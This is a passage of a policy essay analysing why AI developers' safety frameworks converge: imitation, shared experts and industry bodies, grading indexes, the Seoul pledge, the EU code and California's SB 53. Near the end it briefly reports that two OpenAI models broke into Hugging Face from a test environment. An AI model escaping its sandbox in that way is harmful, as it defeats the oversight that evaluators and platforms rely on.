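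Copying a practice may improve a company's reputation even if it doesn't improve its results. Staw and Epstein (2000) studied companies associated with popular management techniques, such as quality programs and team-based work. These companies did not perform better economically, but people admired them more and thought them more innovative and better managed. Their chief executives were also paid more. Admiration may explain some of the association, since journalists probably write more about the management methods of companies that people already admire. Still, if something goes wrong, a developer with the usual kind of framework can say that it did what its most respected peers did.

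### Cities and hospitals

Copying is hard to observe directly, so researchers have compared early adopters of a practice with late ones. In 1983 Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published the classic study of this kind, on the spread of civil service rules among American cities between 1880 and 1935. The rules required cities to hire staff on merit, where party bosses had previously given jobs to supporters. The reformers often came from elite families who had lost local office to party organizations with immigrant support. Before about 1915, cities seem to have adopted the rules to solve particular problems, and a city's characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt them. Among later adopters, the same characteristics predicted much less. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that these later cities adopted the rules because people had come to expect them of a proper city government.

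That conclusion rests partly on the study's failure to find practical reasons why later cities adopted civil service rules. Those cities may have had reasons that the researchers did not measure, or the rules may have become easier to introduce once other cities had worked out the details. The study also measured whether cities adopted the rules, not how closely they followed a standard version.

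In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study which version of total quality management each adopted. Total quality management is a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance. Early adopters customized the methods and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up the standard form.

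According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, Westphal and colleagues expected hospitals that adopted quality programs later to conform more closely to what others had done, and closer conformity to bring more legitimacy but less efficiency. They also expected that having many partners with quality programs would make an early adopter conform less and a late adopter conform more. Presumably partners first help one another to experiment, and later pass on what everyone has come to regard as the correct program. The results strongly supported the overall theory.

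Tolbert and Zucker later described this as a process with stages. A few organizations first devise their own, quite different solutions to a problem. If the practice spreads, its supporters start to explain in general terms which organizations have the problem and why this practice is the answer. The forms should then become more alike. Much later, people take the practice for granted, so it survives changes of staff and nobody remembers why it began.

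If safety frameworks have followed the same path, the developers that published theirs in the rush before the Paris summit of February 2025 should have customized them less than the first developers did.

### Borrowed names

Arbitrary details are the best textual evidence of copying. Two developers that are both worried about biological weapons will both write about biological weapons, whether or not either has read the other's document. They have much less reason to choose the same label for a threshold or the same number of risk levels. (Mapmakers used to add streets that did not exist in order to catch plagiarists, which works for the same reason.)

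Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", a term it had used since May 2024. Nine months later, Amazon published a framework built around "Critical Capability Thresholds". In the excerpts that METR collected, both terms describe capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and both companies respond by adding safeguards. As Anterola and colleagues note, the Seoul commitments, which both companies had signed, already called for thresholds for severe risks, so Amazon could have adopted thresholds without imitating Google DeepMind. Imitation might explain the shared phrase "critical capability", but the phrase is only two words, neither of them unusual in this field.

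Microsoft also uses the same four risk levels as OpenAI's first framework of December 2023: low, medium, high and critical. Both companies put a model that helps an expert create "a highly dangerous novel threat" in the critical level for weapons, and Microsoft probably borrowed that phrase from OpenAI. But Microsoft's critical level requires a meaningful improvement in the expert's ability, whereas OpenAI's requires that the model enable the expert to create the threat.

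Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and sold products based on its models. It could have used OpenAI's levels to avoid classifying the same model twice, and the two companies' staff could have talked to each other. The shared wording is good evidence that one company took text from the other, but much weaker evidence that it did so because of uncertainty.

### Did the late adopters customize less?

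Several late adopters departed from the leaders more than the leaders departed from one another. xAI organized its framework around malicious use and loss of control, with benchmark scores as thresholds. In METR's comparison, NVIDIA lists persuasion among its risks and bases a model's risk category on its intended use and autonomy as well as its capabilities. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure computer code, and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which have good reason to worry about insecure code and discrimination claims, so it seems to have fitted its framework to its own needs, which is how early adopters behave according to the theory.

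Meta, another late adopter, kept the leaders' general structure but set its thresholds differently, starting from catastrophic outcomes and working back to the scenarios that could produce them. For chemical and biological weapons, it listed three outcomes and five scenarios, including one in which a well-resourced group improves a moderately dangerous agent until it matches a highly dangerous one.

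The same pattern seems to appear when similarity is measured using METR's nine elements. The average similarity between pairs is 1.00 among the three developers that published before the Seoul summit and 0.67 among the seven Western developers that published after it. The hospital study would instead suggest that late adopters are more alike.

This is a poor test, though, because METR based its list on the three early frameworks. METR's table also uses the texts of December 2025, after the early developers had revised their frameworks. And a missing element does not necessarily indicate customization. Cohere may have left out capability thresholds because they do not suit its business, but a company might also leave out a testing schedule because it has not yet written one.

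Twelve cases would be very few even with a perfect measure. Of the twelve frameworks, including those of Naver and G42, six contain all nine elements. If publication date made no difference at all, the chance that the three earliest frameworks would all be among those six is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (12 × 11 × 10) = 1/11

or about 9%. Westphal and colleagues had more than two thousand hospitals and could compare similar ones that adopted at different times. Among the AI developers, the earliest to publish were also among the most capable, and most of the others published within a couple of weeks of one another. It is impossible to separate the effect of being late from the effect of being a different kind of company.

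The timescales also differ, since civil service rules took decades to spread and the twelve frameworks appeared within seventeen months. Perhaps the standard form had not settled by February 2025, in which case the two-stage theory would not yet predict conformity. I would give this explanation little weight, because it could reconcile the theory with almost any result.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

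Developers can copy one another's decisions to weaken or drop safety commitments as easily as they can copy the commitments themselves. The three leading developers have all written documents that make their safeguards depend in some way on what their rivals do.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in version 2 covered a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its model would add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

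Under Version 3.0, which METR dates to February 2026, Anthropic's promise to delay now holds only while the company believes it is well ahead of its rivals. In less than two and a half years, an exception for a rogue state had become part of the normal rule. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic has described safety as "a collective action problem", since the total risk depends on what several developers do.

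OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to staying more protective than the other developer.

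Google DeepMind is less explicit about what it would do. In its September 2025 version, it wrote that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. It went further in the February 2025 version, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

A respectable argument supports such clauses. Suppose a rival has released a model without safeguards that adds 100 units of expected harm a year. A second company has an equally capable model, which would add only 5 more units without safeguards, because most people who want to misuse such a model already use the first one. If safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the second company's safeguards would prevent 4.5 units, compared with 90 for the same cost if it were the only company with such a model.

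But the rival can make the same calculation. With no safeguards at either company, the total is 105 units. It falls only to about 100 if one company adds safeguards, but to 10.5 if both do. So each company can have good reason to do little while the other does little, even though both would prefer the safer outcome. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival helps somewhat, but OpenAI could keep it and still lower its standards a long way if the rival's were low enough.

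Anterola and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily compare or audit the thresholds. A developer can therefore weaken its conditions while still claiming much the same commitments as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to weaken their conditions too.

### Imitation or competition

Competitive pressure explains most of this loosening without imitation. A developer that stops work while its rivals continue may lose customers, investors and staff. Its managers would want to avoid that even if they faced no uncertainty and had no respected example to follow. Tolbert and Zucker made a similar objection to much of the research on institutions. They argued that dependence on others for resources already explains why organizations in similar environments adopt similar structures, so institutional theory adds little in such cases.

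The two explanations differ in what they imply about the followers. Competition would lead the companies racing at the frontier to loosen promises that could delay their models. Imitation would lead companies outside the race to follow them, as they followed the original template. By September 2026, Amazon, Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA had not revised their frameworks, although OpenAI's clause had been public for seventeen months. The developers known to have weakened a commitment to stop or withhold a model, such as Anthropic and Meta, compete directly to build leading models.

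This favors the competition explanation only moderately. Cohere had no halting condition to weaken, and NVIDIA's was already vague, so the comparison depends mainly on Amazon and Magic. Either company might have left its framework unchanged because nobody was paying attention to it. A company that never expects to reach its thresholds also has little reason to revise them.

Anthropic also fits the imitation explanation poorly, because it published the first framework, which already contained an exception for the conduct of others. The clauses also differ in wording and scope, as one would expect if three companies had responded separately to the same race.

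Imitation may still have affected how companies loosened their promises, even if competition supplied the motive. Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to lower their safeguards but promised to be open about it, and competition alone gives a company no reason to make that promise. OpenAI's staff might have taken the idea from Anthropic's footnote, or thought of it themselves, since it is a fairly obvious way to make the clause more acceptable. An example from a developer with a reputation for caution also makes a retreat easier to defend, because a critic who objects to OpenAI's clause has to explain why Anthropic's was any better.

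### Why researchers see imitation so often

In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein published a study of how other researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's article. Researchers writing in leading journals had concentrated on imitation and paid much less attention to coercion and professional norms, although DiMaggio and Powell had not ranked imitation above the other two. Mizruchi and Fein connected this to a preference in North American research for explanations in which managers make their own choices over those in which somebody more powerful makes them comply.

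They also objected to how researchers identified imitation. Researchers might count the firms in an industry that already have a practice, find that other firms become more likely to adopt it as the number rises, and conclude that they are copying. But the number would also rise if a large customer demanded the practice from one supplier after another, or if graduates of the same professional schools took it to each new employer.

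The same objection applies to Amazon and Google DeepMind. Amazon's staff may have read Google DeepMind's framework and borrowed its central term. But both companies had signed a pledge to set thresholds, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where their safety staff could have picked up the same vocabulary. The two published texts can't show which of these happened. Earlier drafts or an account of how the frameworks were written might, but neither company has published either.

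## Shared experts, evaluators and an industry body

Amazon and Google DeepMind both use the phrase "critical capability". If their staff picked it up from the same colleagues and advisers, the similarity is a case of normative isomorphism, and neither company may have copied the other.

DiMaggio and Powell traced this kind of sameness to the professions. Universities teach people proper practice, new ideas spread between employers through professional networks, and employers reinforce the effect by recruiting from the same few places. They predicted that organizations would become more alike the more their managers took part in trade and professional associations.

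AI safety has no license or qualifying exam, but the field is small, and a few organizations in it deal with nearly all the leading developers.

### METR and the first framework

METR was still called ARC Evals when Anthropic published the first framework. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked the group for its expertise, particularly in testing whether models can act autonomously, and credited it with originating a broader policy idea that "inspired our approach". A week later, ARC Evals published its own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out what such a policy should cover, including how outsiders could check that a developer was keeping its commitments and how to prevent rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

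The group had already been "consulting with several parties", according to a forum copy of the same post, ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies*. The post's definition of a responsible scaling policy contains most of the template. Such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improve.

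Anthropic had no earlier framework to copy, but it had an adviser with a design for one. This is the best-documented case of expert influence on any of the frameworks, because Anthropic acknowledged the advice.

The evidence for METR's influence on later frameworks is more circumstantial. METR published its catalogue of common elements in August 2024 and updated it that November, before most of the followers had published anything. METR meant the catalogue as a description, but a company drafting a framework that winter could easily have used it as a checklist, because it listed the usual parts alongside sample passages from the leading developers. METR has also written two example frameworks, one of them for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and offers to talk to developers considering a policy. It presents the examples as illustrations, not recommendations, and says that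 listing a company's policy does not mean endorsing it.

An offer of help is not evidence that anyone accepted it. Developers have also left out parts of METR's original idea. Only Anthropic uses the name "responsible scaling policy", and Cohere and NVIDIA published frameworks without the capability thresholds central to ARC Evals' definition.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that works on safety practices for the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its operating revenue was about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. These sums are small for its members, so any influence it has on them probably comes through its meetings and publications. Each of the six companies has one seat on the board, and most board members work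 in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The field's shared experts therefore include people who deal with governments as well as people who test models.

The Frontier Model Forum's most relevant publication is a short brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The Forum based it on the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and described the result as "a preliminary consensus among member firms". The brief refers to METR's catalogue and to only a handful of published frameworks, so the Forum must have written it between August 2024 and the rush of new frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had not yet published theirs. The brief cites four frameworks as examples, three from members (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and one from Magic.

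The consensus has five components:

- **Risk identification.** A framework should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. The Forum noted that developers did not broadly agree on any further dangers, such as increasingly autonomous systems.
- **Thresholds.** A developer should define when a model needs stronger safeguards and explain why it chose that point. Capability thresholds were the best current practice, but a developer could also use estimates of likelihood or severity.
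- **Assessment.** A developer should explain how and when it will test, for example after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in relevant capabilities.
- **Mitigation.** A developer should describe its safeguards at each threshold, and restrict development and deployment if they are not good enough.
- **Governance.** A developer should explain who ensures compliance, who oversees the process and how it will revise the framework.

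These components cover eight of METR's nine elements fairly directly. The exception is a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, although the Forum recommended testing models before adding safeguards.

The brief may help explain why Amazon's framework has a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development. In the main text, the Forum gave restricting "further development and public deployment" as an example of appropriate action, but its summary table asked for a commitment to pause development *or* deployment, which Amazon's framework satisfies. This could easily be a coincidence, since Amazon's staff may have had their own reasons for omitting a condition for halting development.

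The brief is also limited as evidence that the Forum spread these practices. The Forum matched the brief's components to numbered promises in the Seoul commitments, which most Forum members had already signed.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum began a series of technical reports on how to put the frameworks into practice, covering capability assessments, risk taxonomies and thresholds, mitigations, and third-party assessments. In its introduction to the series, the Forum observed growing agreement on the high-level structure of frameworks but "significant variation" in how developers implement them. All twelve developers had published frameworks by then, so the reports cannot have caused the similarities among the first versions. They could make later versions more alike, as the Forum wants. It argued that harmonizing would clarify what counts as adequate safety and let outsiders compare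 companies' assurances.

The Forum also held an event on harmonizing frameworks alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, the month seven developers published theirs. The ten panelists included Chris Painter of METR and Chloe Touzet of SaferAI, which later graded all twelve frameworks. The event came too late to change the documents companies were about to release, but it shows that the people who write, catalogue and grade the frameworks were already in close contact.

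The Forum may also make developers more alike in ways their published texts would not reveal. It manages a $12 million research fund, which paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. If several developers use the same test, they may judge biological risk similarly, even if they word their thresholds differently.

### People who move between the organizations

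Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as ARC Evals. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The Chinese journalist 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's AI standards center. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, also worked at OpenAI. David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute and later joined the panel that grades developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

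Careers like these make it likely that the same ideas reached developers, evaluators and governments, but they do not show that any particular threshold or test moved with the person. To show this, a researcher would need to find a developer that hired someone from a rival and then revised its framework to resemble the rival's. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Do the Forum's members have fuller frameworks?

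If shared experts made the frameworks alike, those of the Forum's members should match the template more closely than those of developers outside it. METR's table allows a rough test, which must exclude Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because METR derived its list from their frameworks.

Seven Western developers remain. The members Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have 9, 9 and 8 of the nine elements. The non-members Magic, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere have 7, 6, 5 and 4. The number of ways to choose three developers from seven is

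(7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35

and only one of those groups consists of the top three. If membership made no difference, the members would take the top three places once in 35 draws, or about 3% of the time. The result is slightly weaker with the two non-Western developers included, since G42 is not a member but has all nine elements. Four of the 84 possible groups of three would then have at least as many elements as the actual members do, or about 5%.

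The difference is especially clear in the commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. All three members make this commitment, and none of the four Western non-members does. Journalists and politicians would hardly notice it, but specialists care about it a great deal, so it is the kind of detail that ought to spread through them.

Size and resources could also explain this pattern. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among the world's largest companies. Their legal and compliance staff routinely write long policies, and they can afford to hire people who know how to test a model thoroughly. Magic and Cohere are far smaller. The larger companies might therefore have written fuller frameworks even without the Forum.

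The Forum's admission rules make cause and effect harder to separate. A member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also intend to contribute to the Forum's work and have a safety record, which it can demonstrate through documentation, review processes and research. A company that is good at producing safety documents is more likely to get in, so membership could be a result of the habits it is meant to explain.

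Company size doesn't explain everything either. NVIDIA is one of the world's most valuable companies, but its framework has only five elements, while the framework from Magic, a startup, has seven. But NVIDIA mainly sells chips and may have assigned few people to a document about its own models. G42 had SaferAI's help, so its framework's nine elements are consistent with expert influence by another route.

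Membership also seems to be linked more to having the expected sections than to filling them well. In Stelling and colleagues' grading, the three members again score highest, but Microsoft and Amazon only narrowly. The test offers some evidence that the Forum spread the template among its members, but it does little to rule out the explanation that big companies write fuller policies.

### Grades as a source of pressure

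Outsiders can grade a company whether or not it joins the Forum. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies from A+ to F in six areas, using public information and a company survey that five of the nine completed.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
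|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Such grades could make frameworks more alike because the graders give different companies much the same advice. They recommended that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable and link them to levels of risk, and their advice to Anthropic was very similar. They told Mistral and the three Chinese companies to publish a full framework. SaferAI designed the criteria for this part of the index and supplied some of the evidence, although the panel did its own scoring. A company that tried to raise its grade would therefore be following a standard designed by one of the field's small circle of experts.

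It is less clear whether companies respond to the index. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, and the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta's new framework was more detailed about identifying risks. But the institute also connected the recent round of updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, which would have given the company a reason to revise its framework even without the index. Low grades evidently do not compel cooperation. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, did not return the survey.

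The grades also depend mostly on what companies disclose, and the institute says it cannot verify their claims independently. A company may therefore find it easier to earn credit for a longer document than for safer conduct that outsiders cannot see. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ even though it had dropped its promise not to release a "high" risk model two months before the graders received their evidence. The framework is only one of six graded areas, so other improvements may account for the rise, and the graders did criticize Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for weakening their pledges to pause.

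### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried something similar, with results that were easier to measure. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later set up Responsible Care, a program that required members to adopt codes of conduct on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years the program had no explicit penalties for members that failed to follow the codes.

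Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions to compare members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. They found no evidence that the program had made its members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly. King and Lenox also considered whether the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described could make members comply without penalties, and concluded that self-interest could overcome those pressures.

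An invented example shows the incentive. Six companies share a good reputation because they belong to the same program. One of them saves $10 million by quietly skipping a safeguard, and the resulting scandal costs the industry $30 million, spread equally. That company gains $5 million overall, while the group as a whole loses $20 million. If nobody finds out, the company keeps the full $10 million. Companies with poor records may also have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like everyone else.

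The comparison with the Forum is imperfect because the Forum asks for a record of safety before it admits a company, and its briefs are guidance rather than a code that members must adopt. But its annual report describes no penalty for members that ignore the guidance. Outsiders would also find it much harder to catch an AI developer cutting corners, since no government register records near-catastrophes the way one records emissions.

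There is still a good case for industry bodies. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and they can revise a testing standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. They also have reason to watch one another, because an accident at one company could bring harsh regulation on all of them. The usual example of self-regulation that works is the inspection body that the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects and grades plants, and a federal regulator with real powers backs it. King and Lenox's result is a reason to doubt codes without sanctions, but it doesn't show how well an industry body with sanctions might work.

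### The planned Standards Authority

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three companies behind the earliest frameworks were planning a standards body of their own. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The planned body is modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

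The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors, according to reports summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 adds that it would clarify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This would go well beyond the Forum's briefs and could settle some of the differences in meaning that the frameworks leave open.

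The planners have considered Barnes and Christiano as possible scientific advisers, though they had not approached everyone on their list. If either took the post, someone close to the template's origin would help decide what it requires of the whole industry. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry worry that the Authority would shut competitors out of setting the standards. Meyer and Rowan expected powerful organizations to try to write their own procedures into public rules, and this plan looks like a fairly direct example.

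The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to LI, it stalled after the chief executives of Meta and NVIDIA opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The Authority's model, FINRA, can fine and expel brokers, and a federal agency supervises it. The reports describe no enforcement powers or government supervision for the Authority, which would make it more like Responsible Care.

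Commentators disagree about how much that matters. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, which a regulator under White House control could not provide. An earlier Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argued that the success of a body modeled on FINRA would depend on how its founders design it. Gadinis's argument is strongest if the Authority is independent of the companies as well as of the president, but the three largest companies likely to be subject to its standards are creating it.

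Government bodies have meanwhile taken on some of the same work. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, a new federal task force told one of its officials to set up mechanisms for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Incident reporting is also one of the Authority's planned jobs.

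The Authority was still a plan in the autumn reports. Its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but they had not settled its membership rules, its leadership or whether it would test models itself.

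## Pledges and laws that require a framework

In 2026 the White House told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree on safety standards among themselves. No law required them to, but they are now planning a Standards Authority. Sociologists would count this as coercive pressure, a term DiMaggio and Powell used for much more than legal commands. Organizations might experience coercion as force, persuasion or an invitation to collude, and it could come from any organization they depended on or from society's expectations. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that the more the organizations in a field dealt with the state, the more alike they would become.

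AI developers may well go along with a government request that carries no penalty, because the government has other powers over them. Five developers have agreements that let a federal center test their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In June 2026 the US government used an export control order to block access to two of Anthropic's models for anyone who was not a US citizen.

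The pressure to publish safety frameworks began as a request in May 2024. By August 2026 it included possible European fines of more than a billion euros for the largest companies.

### The Seoul pledge and the Paris deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments at a summit they hosted together. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to:

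- assess their models' risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, including how they would secure unreleased model weights
- set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all
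- give named people responsibility for all this, and enough resources
- tell the public how they were doing it, unless openness would increase the risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information

This is most of the template. But each company could choose its own thresholds, and the text contained no penalty for missing the deadline.

The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to Zhu's dates, five signatories had published frameworks by the end of 2024, and Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week before the summit. xAI released a draft on the opening day and Cohere published on the second and last day, bringing the total to eleven of the twenty signatories. NVIDIA published six days late. Most companies used all of the nearly nine months they had to write a framework.

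Eight signatories are missing from that count. METR lists six of them as having no framework: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The other two are IBM, which summarized its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection had a fair excuse, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. Mistral's absence is more striking because it is based in Paris. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's graders were still advising it to publish a full framework.

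Ten of the thirteen Western signatories of the pledge published frameworks (77%), compared with two of the seven from elsewhere (29%). This fits the idea that informal pressure depends on who is watching. The Western companies faced regulators, journalists and advocacy groups that had taken an interest in the pledge, and six of them belonged to the same industry body. They also included most of the richest developers and those with the most capable models, so they had more staff to write a framework and more to cover in it.

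The pledge can explain some of the frameworks' content as well as their timing. If companies wrote their frameworks to match the pledge's list, the elements on it should be more common than others. All ten Western frameworks have provisions for weight security, deployment safeguards and accountability, which are all in the Seoul text. The text doesn't mention bringing out a model's full abilities during testing, and only six of the ten frameworks commit to this, making it the least common element METR looked for.

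The promise to halt fits less well. Every Western developer signed it, but by METR's count Amazon, Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA and xAI published frameworks that lack a condition for halting development, a condition for halting deployment, or both. A company could argue that "develop or deploy" commits it to only one of the two, but Cohere has neither. The pledge seems to have been more effective at getting companies to publish a framework than at getting them to include promises that could be expensive to keep.

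### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the missing detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

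The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk. The developer first writes a framework. For each model, it then considers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, which must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It decides in advance what it will do at each tier, and before release it sends the regulator a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

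The tiers are capability thresholds under another name, so a developer that already followed the template would have found much of the chapter familiar. The code would also have given that developer some new work, because it requires evaluation by independent outsiders unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. CSIS reports that even this reduced requirement provoked heated debate, with industry objecting that it went beyond the Act.

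The Act's duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, and order a developer to fix problems or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

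The AI Office has few staff for the amount it must monitor. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高.

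### California's SB 53 and the laws that followed

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

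The developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

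SB 53 contains no minimum standard for the thresholds. A developer could set them far too high and still comply, provided it published them and followed its own framework.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Companies that sign | Signatories with models presumed or designated to pose systemic risk | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
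| Dangers | Severe risks that the company identifies | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and others the company identifies | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public, with redactions |
| Outside evaluation | Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Required, with exceptions | Explain whether and how the company uses it |
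| Incident reports | None | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest penalty | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The two sets of legal duties have more in common than their penalties do. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could gain €100 million by skipping a required safeguard. If money is all it cares about, a fine will deter it only if

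p × F > €100 million

where F is the fine and p is the chance of having to pay it. The European maximum is 3% of €50 billion, or €1.5 billion, so a chance of about 7% is enough. California's maximum for one violation is less than €1 million, which would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. Real companies also worry about lawsuits, customers and repeated fines, so SB 53 is not toothless. But most of its force probably comes from making a broken promise public and official.

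New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, which requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. By mid-2026 Illinois had approved S.B. 315, a similar bill that also requires outside evaluation. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered a new task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws.

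### One company with two frameworks

It isn't obvious which developers SB 53 covers. CSIS noted that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three notable models had passed 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These are outside estimates, and companies know their own figures. Anthropic has no model in that count but published a document to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect.

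Anthropic calls this document its Frontier Compliance Framework. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI also added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in 2026 and has left its Preparedness Framework unchanged since April 2025.

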